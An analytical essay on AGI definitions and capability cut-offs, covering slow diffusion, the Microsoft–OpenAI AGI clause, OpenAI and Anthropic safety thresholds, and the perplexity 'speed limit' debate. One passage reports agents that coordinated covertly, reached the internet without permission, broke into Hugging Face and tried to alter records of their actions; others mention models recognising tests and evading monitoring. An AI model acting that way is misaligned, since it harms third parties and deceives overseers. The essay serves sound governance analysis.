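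The evidence for slow diffusion is strong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The app marketplaces are further evidence, since the number of apps has grown but their use has not. In a conversation about AI timelines, former Epoch AI researchers Erdil and Barnett discussed why impressive abilities can have modest economic effects. Erdil said mathematics is just one input to a process with probably hundreds of bottlenecks, so automating it wouldn't suddenly produce many new technologies. Both expected ordinary abilities, such as carrying out a plan when circumstances change, to matter more.

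Slow diffusion is a much weaker objection to acceleration inside an AI company. The company can use a new model for its own research almost immediately, without persuading customers or retraining an industry. METR found that Anthropic's acceleration involved models that the public couldn't use. An observer who looked only at the wider economy could therefore miss the acceleration for months.

However, faster AI research doesn't necessarily speed up growth everywhere. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most paid work. AI can test a faster algorithm in minutes, but a company may need months to find out whether a new business plan works. Learning the effects of taking a drug for decades would still take decades, however intelligent the AI. Even Anthropic, which thinks AI that builds its own successors is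 plausible, doesn't expect it to transform daily life immediately.

Slow diffusion also protects less against harm than against economic disruption. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Someone who used AI to design a dangerous virus wouldn't need the rest of society to adopt AI first.

Capability and power are different, but AI systems can use their capabilities to gain power that people haven't granted them. In 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. As Chan and colleagues describe, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to alter the records of their actions. But their capabilities didn't give them lasting control. OpenAI temporarily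 shut down the software service it used for training and paused some training for two weeks while it tightened security.

The critics are most convincing about announcements. When Brockman said that AGI had arrived, nobody learned how fast AI was speeding up research or whether its developers could control it. But a threshold in AI development could still be a reason to act. A measurement showing that AI research had begun to sustain its own acceleration would matter whether or not anyone called the system AGI, and some proposals to pace AI development would use such measurements. To make them, outsiders would need data that companies mostly keep private, such as how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents.

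### Naming the milestone

Toner would replace the word "AGI" with specific milestones, and suggests several for people who expect a major change. One is fully automated AI research, which could set off an intelligence explosion. Another is AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause massive, permanent job losses. This second milestone matters for the claim that workers will move to new tasks, because they can do so only while AI learns those tasks more slowly than people do.

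These milestones are more useful than AGI because each has a stated effect that people can argue about and look for, but they still need definitions. Cunningham and colleagues count AI research as automatable when AI can by itself make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. A company could reach that point and still employ researchers. OpenAI's goals are less demanding. It says that in September 2026 it reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. The automated researcher it wants by March 2028 would still work under human supervision.

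The difference between mostly and fully automated research matters a great deal. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Despite this rapid increase, if AI did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would be only 1.35 times as fast. Even at 99%, the tasks left to people could still limit the pace. Anyone tracking progress towards full automation should therefore report which tasks remain and how long they take, as well as the percentage.

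Toner's most demanding economic milestone is self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people for energy, chips or anything else. Self-sufficiency would require robots, mines, factories and power stations as well as software. An AI system that could do 99% of this work might be enormously productive, but it would still depend on the people who did the last 1%.

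## Cut-offs in contracts and safety rules

Anthropic can report that AI completed 26% of its research work and let readers judge how much that matters, but contracts and safety rules need a cut-off to determine whether a payment is due or whether a company may release a model. Someone has to choose the cut-off, how to test for it, and who makes the final decision. For years, Microsoft and OpenAI used AGI itself as a cut-off in their partnership.

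### The Microsoft and OpenAI clause

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and had put in more than $13 billion by October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). In return it got a licence to OpenAI's technology and a share of its revenue. The original licence and other commercial terms excluded AGI, as defined in OpenAI's Charter, and OpenAI's board was to determine when the company had reached it, according to OpenAI's description of its corporate structure.

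The clause made the definition of AGI worth a great deal of money and gave OpenAI sole say over it. OpenAI could gain from declaring AGI early, while Microsoft could gain from a later declaration. Fortune reports that Microsoft feared a premature declaration.

In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial test. OpenAI would have reached AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the most that its earliest investors could receive. Neither company mentioned this test when it announced the later versions of the deal. Profit is easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", but it depends on the market as well as the AI. A highly capable system with many competitors could earn far less than a much narrower product with none. If the test was based on what a system could earn rather than what it had earned, someone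 would also have to forecast its profits.

In October 2025, the companies signed a new agreement that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. But OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft would still end if the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would have to stay within limits on computing power.

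TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* credited the panel with ending months of uncertainty over who would decide. But OpenAI's announcement didn't say whether the experts would vote on each requirement for AGI or only on the conclusion, and the verdict can depend on which they do. Suppose AGI requires breadth, autonomy and expert skill, and three panellists each think a system lacks a different one. Two of the three would then agree that the system meets any given requirement, so it would pass a vote on each, even though all three panellists conclude that it isn't AGI.

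In February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement, quoted by Willison, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Two months later they dropped the trigger. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's revenue payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft would stop sharing its own revenue with OpenAI. Willison took the new wording to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Brockman confirmed this in September.

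| | Original terms | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Nobody needs to |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Excludes AGI | Through 2032, including AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's access to research methods | Excludes AGI | Until verified AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not stated in the announcement |
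| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Exclude AGI | Until verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

The April terms are workable because neither company has to know what AGI is. If the October terms had still applied when Brockman said that AGI had arrived, OpenAI would have had to decide whether to formally declare it. The drawback of fixed dates is that they don't change with the technology. If OpenAI builds something in 2028 that transforms the economy, Microsoft keeps its licence for years afterwards. That is tolerable in a deal about money, since both companies can bargain over the risk in advance. But fixed dates would work poorly in a safety rule, because the danger from a model depends on what it can do.

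### Separate lines for separate dangers

AI companies' safety frameworks set different capability cut-offs for each danger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has levels called "High" and "Critical". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its November models, assesses biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement separately.

OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown weaknesses in secure systems by itself, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach this level. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* describes the evidence. Without the public version's safeguards, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known weaknesses into working attacks. GPT-5.6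 Sol, which OpenAI had not classed as Critical, scored 78.5%. In expert-led tests, Astra also found unknown weaknesses in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran code outside the browser's protective sandbox.

The browser attack is better evidence than ExploitBench because it is close to what the definition describes, whereas ExploitBench starts from known weaknesses. No ExploitBench score automatically makes a model Critical. Evaluators use tests to judge whether the model fits a written description, and the company's obligations depend on that judgement.

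For Astra, some of those obligations began before OpenAI finished testing. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" the Critical level. OpenAI tightened security around the model, isolated its test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused any work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. It also planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model before release. After the final classification, OpenAI reserved the most advanced cybersecurity abilities for vetted users.

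Anthropic has two cut-offs for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for weapons that already exist and a higher one for novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower cut-off. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, a stronger model, had not crossed the higher one. A developer can therefore decide that a model needs strict safeguards against one kind of misuse while judging that it is not yet capable enough for a worse kind.

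Biology is harder to test than cybersecurity because evaluators can let a model attack a browser in a closed environment but can't ask it to help someone make a weapon. They rely on substitutes, such as written questions or the inconclusive trial with laboratory novices. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, agreed with Anthropic's judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden leap in ability beforehand.

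### Results near the line

OpenAI's response in August makes sense if a missed danger costs much more than a false alarm. Let p be the probability that a model is over the line, M the cost of treating a dangerous model as safe, and F the cost of treating a safe model as dangerous. Precautions are worthwhile on average if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If missing a danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act as soon as the probability of danger exceeds 5%. It can then loosen the precautions if further tests are reassuring. OpenAI took the same approach in 2025, when its models first showed advanced abilities in biology.

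Random error in the tests is another reason to act early. Suppose evaluators will restrict a model if it solves at least 80% of 50 tasks. A model that would solve 85% of such tasks in the long run would still score below 80% about one time in eight. If the evaluators instead restrict models that score at least 70%, they will miss that model only about one time in 500, but they will also restrict more harmless models.

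More testing doesn't help much if the cut-off is vague. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that this threshold seems to have been crossed already, based on her reading of Anthropic's policy and METR's report on the company's acceleration. If "dramatic" meant twice as fast, METR's best estimate of 1.9 times would fall just short, but its range would include values on both sides. Someone has to decide in advance whether the obligation starts when the best estimate crosses the line or when the top of the range does.

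### Perplexity as a general yardstick

In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a more general kind of cut-off in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring AI intelligence with perplexity, "our closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations.

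Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage that it didn't see in training and, before each token (word fragment), gives a probability to every possible continuation. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI calculates them on its internal code. The perplexities in the table are correct only if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

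| Model | Loss | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later internal model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki favors perplexity because, he argues, it has stayed informative while benchmarks have been replaced. Most of today's tests would have made little sense for GPT-2, but its predictions can still be scored. He also expects new abilities to emerge as loss falls, including ones nobody is testing for. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI much better.

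The proposal therefore needs a second cut-off, for when monitoring is good enough to continue. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives developers a starting point, since it includes tests of how well people can monitor the model both in ordinary conditions and when it is trying to evade monitoring. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date.

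Past figures also don't show a natural threshold. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He also doesn't know the lowest possible loss, since some text is unpredictable even for a perfect model. If the floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half the avoidable error, and a further fall of only 0.05 would remove half of what was left. Equal drops in loss could therefore mean very unequal gains in ability.

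### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for succeeding.

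*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, lists Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz noticed the same weakness over a longer period in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexities despite coming out almost three years apart.

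Companies could also manipulate the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. More subtly, a company could make a model with a loss of 0.80 give one token in every hundred a probability of one in a billion. This would raise the loss to about 1.00, slightly worse than GPT-3.5's. Auditors who inspected the training method would probably catch such crude tricks, but they would find it harder to rule on a company that changed how it divides text into tokens and could give a legitimate reason.

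Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase rewards in ways its developers did not want. Models with more pretraining have shown less misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's automated tests, where scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But he cautions that models have become better at recognising tests, which makes these results harder to interpret.

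He concedes, in favour of OpenAI's proposal, that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning internally, without writing it down where people can check it. If developers mainly fear losing the ability to see how a model reasons, it makes sense to monitor pretraining, even though it is a poor measure of total ability.

The two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Pachocki had already listed the omission of later training as a weakness, and he proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would rely on tests of the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and resident outside auditors. He would also have companies wait before using a new model to build its successor.

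Larsen and colleagues think even a simple perplexity limit would be worth having, as long as a reasonable third party enforced it. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit kept them from using. If a company then broke the rule, or someone stole the methods, progress could catch up very quickly, so they would also limit research on pretraining methods.

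Computing power, an older measure, has a similar problem. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, many of them far less, so some very capable models may fall outside the definition.

### How the cut-off changes a forecast

A forecast of AGI depends on the cut-off as much as a contract does. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median answer of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting events), assuming that it happens this century. At about the same time, Brockman was saying that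 AGI was a couple of years away.

These dates contradict each other less than they seem to, because the institute's standard is very high. The word "every" alone can add years. Suppose that at the start of 2030 AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in half of 800 occupations, and that the ratio of occupations it has mastered to those it hasn't doubles every year. It would master 95% of them in 2034 but take until 2039 to master all but one. A forecaster could therefore expect AI to transform most office work in the early 2030s and still give a much later date for meeting the institute's standard.

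The phrase "assuming that this happens this century" has the opposite effect. If a forecaster sees a 20% chance that it won't happen this century, the median they report is earlier than the year by which they think it will more likely than not have happened. That year is when their conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The panel also answered before the release of Astra and Fable 5.2, so its members might give earlier dates now.

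One of OpenAI's oldest promises depends on such a forecast. In its Charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Under the institute's standard, medians near 2050 suggest that few of the panel would have thought the trigger was close. Under a standard loose enough for Astra to count as AGI, AGI would already exist, and it would be too late to help anyone build it first. OpenAI would also have to judge whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, which gives it another way to conclude that the promise doesn't yet apply.

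### One line or several?

A single AGI line is attractive because everyone could, in theory, stop at the same place. The public could follow it, and a company couldn't avoid it by choosing convenient tests. Coordination matters because a company that is cautious alone can fall behind its rivals. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, at a real competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether its rivals held themselves to comparable standards. Separate frameworks don't solve this problem, because OpenAI's Critical level in biology need not match Anthropic's higher cut-off.

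But a cut-off can coordinate people only if they agree on where it is. Microsoft and OpenAI had an agreed definition of AGI and a strong interest in certainty, yet they chose to replace AGI with dates in their contract. A rule for all developers would have to cover companies with less in common.

The stronger objection to a single AGI threshold is that different dangers emerge at different times. Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity while it still failed most of the office workflows on AutomationBench. If regulators had waited for AI to beat top professionals in every occupation, they would have left Astra unrestricted. Setting the threshold low enough to cover Astra would have imposed the same precautions on its help with tax returns as on its help with cyberattacks. Separate cut-offs would let regulators match each precaution to a specific danger.

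Specific cut-offs cover only the dangers that someone has thought of, and a general measure is most useful for filling this gap. Regulators could require a full set of specific tests, and a search for unexpected abilities, whenever a model's loss fell or its capability score rose by a certain amount. A flawed measure does less damage in this role, because a false alarm leads to extra testing but doesn't by itself stop a release. It could still miss a dangerous model, so evaluators would also need to run the specific tests on a regular schedule. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would give at least as much attention to two other quantities: how much of the work of developing new models AI does, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.
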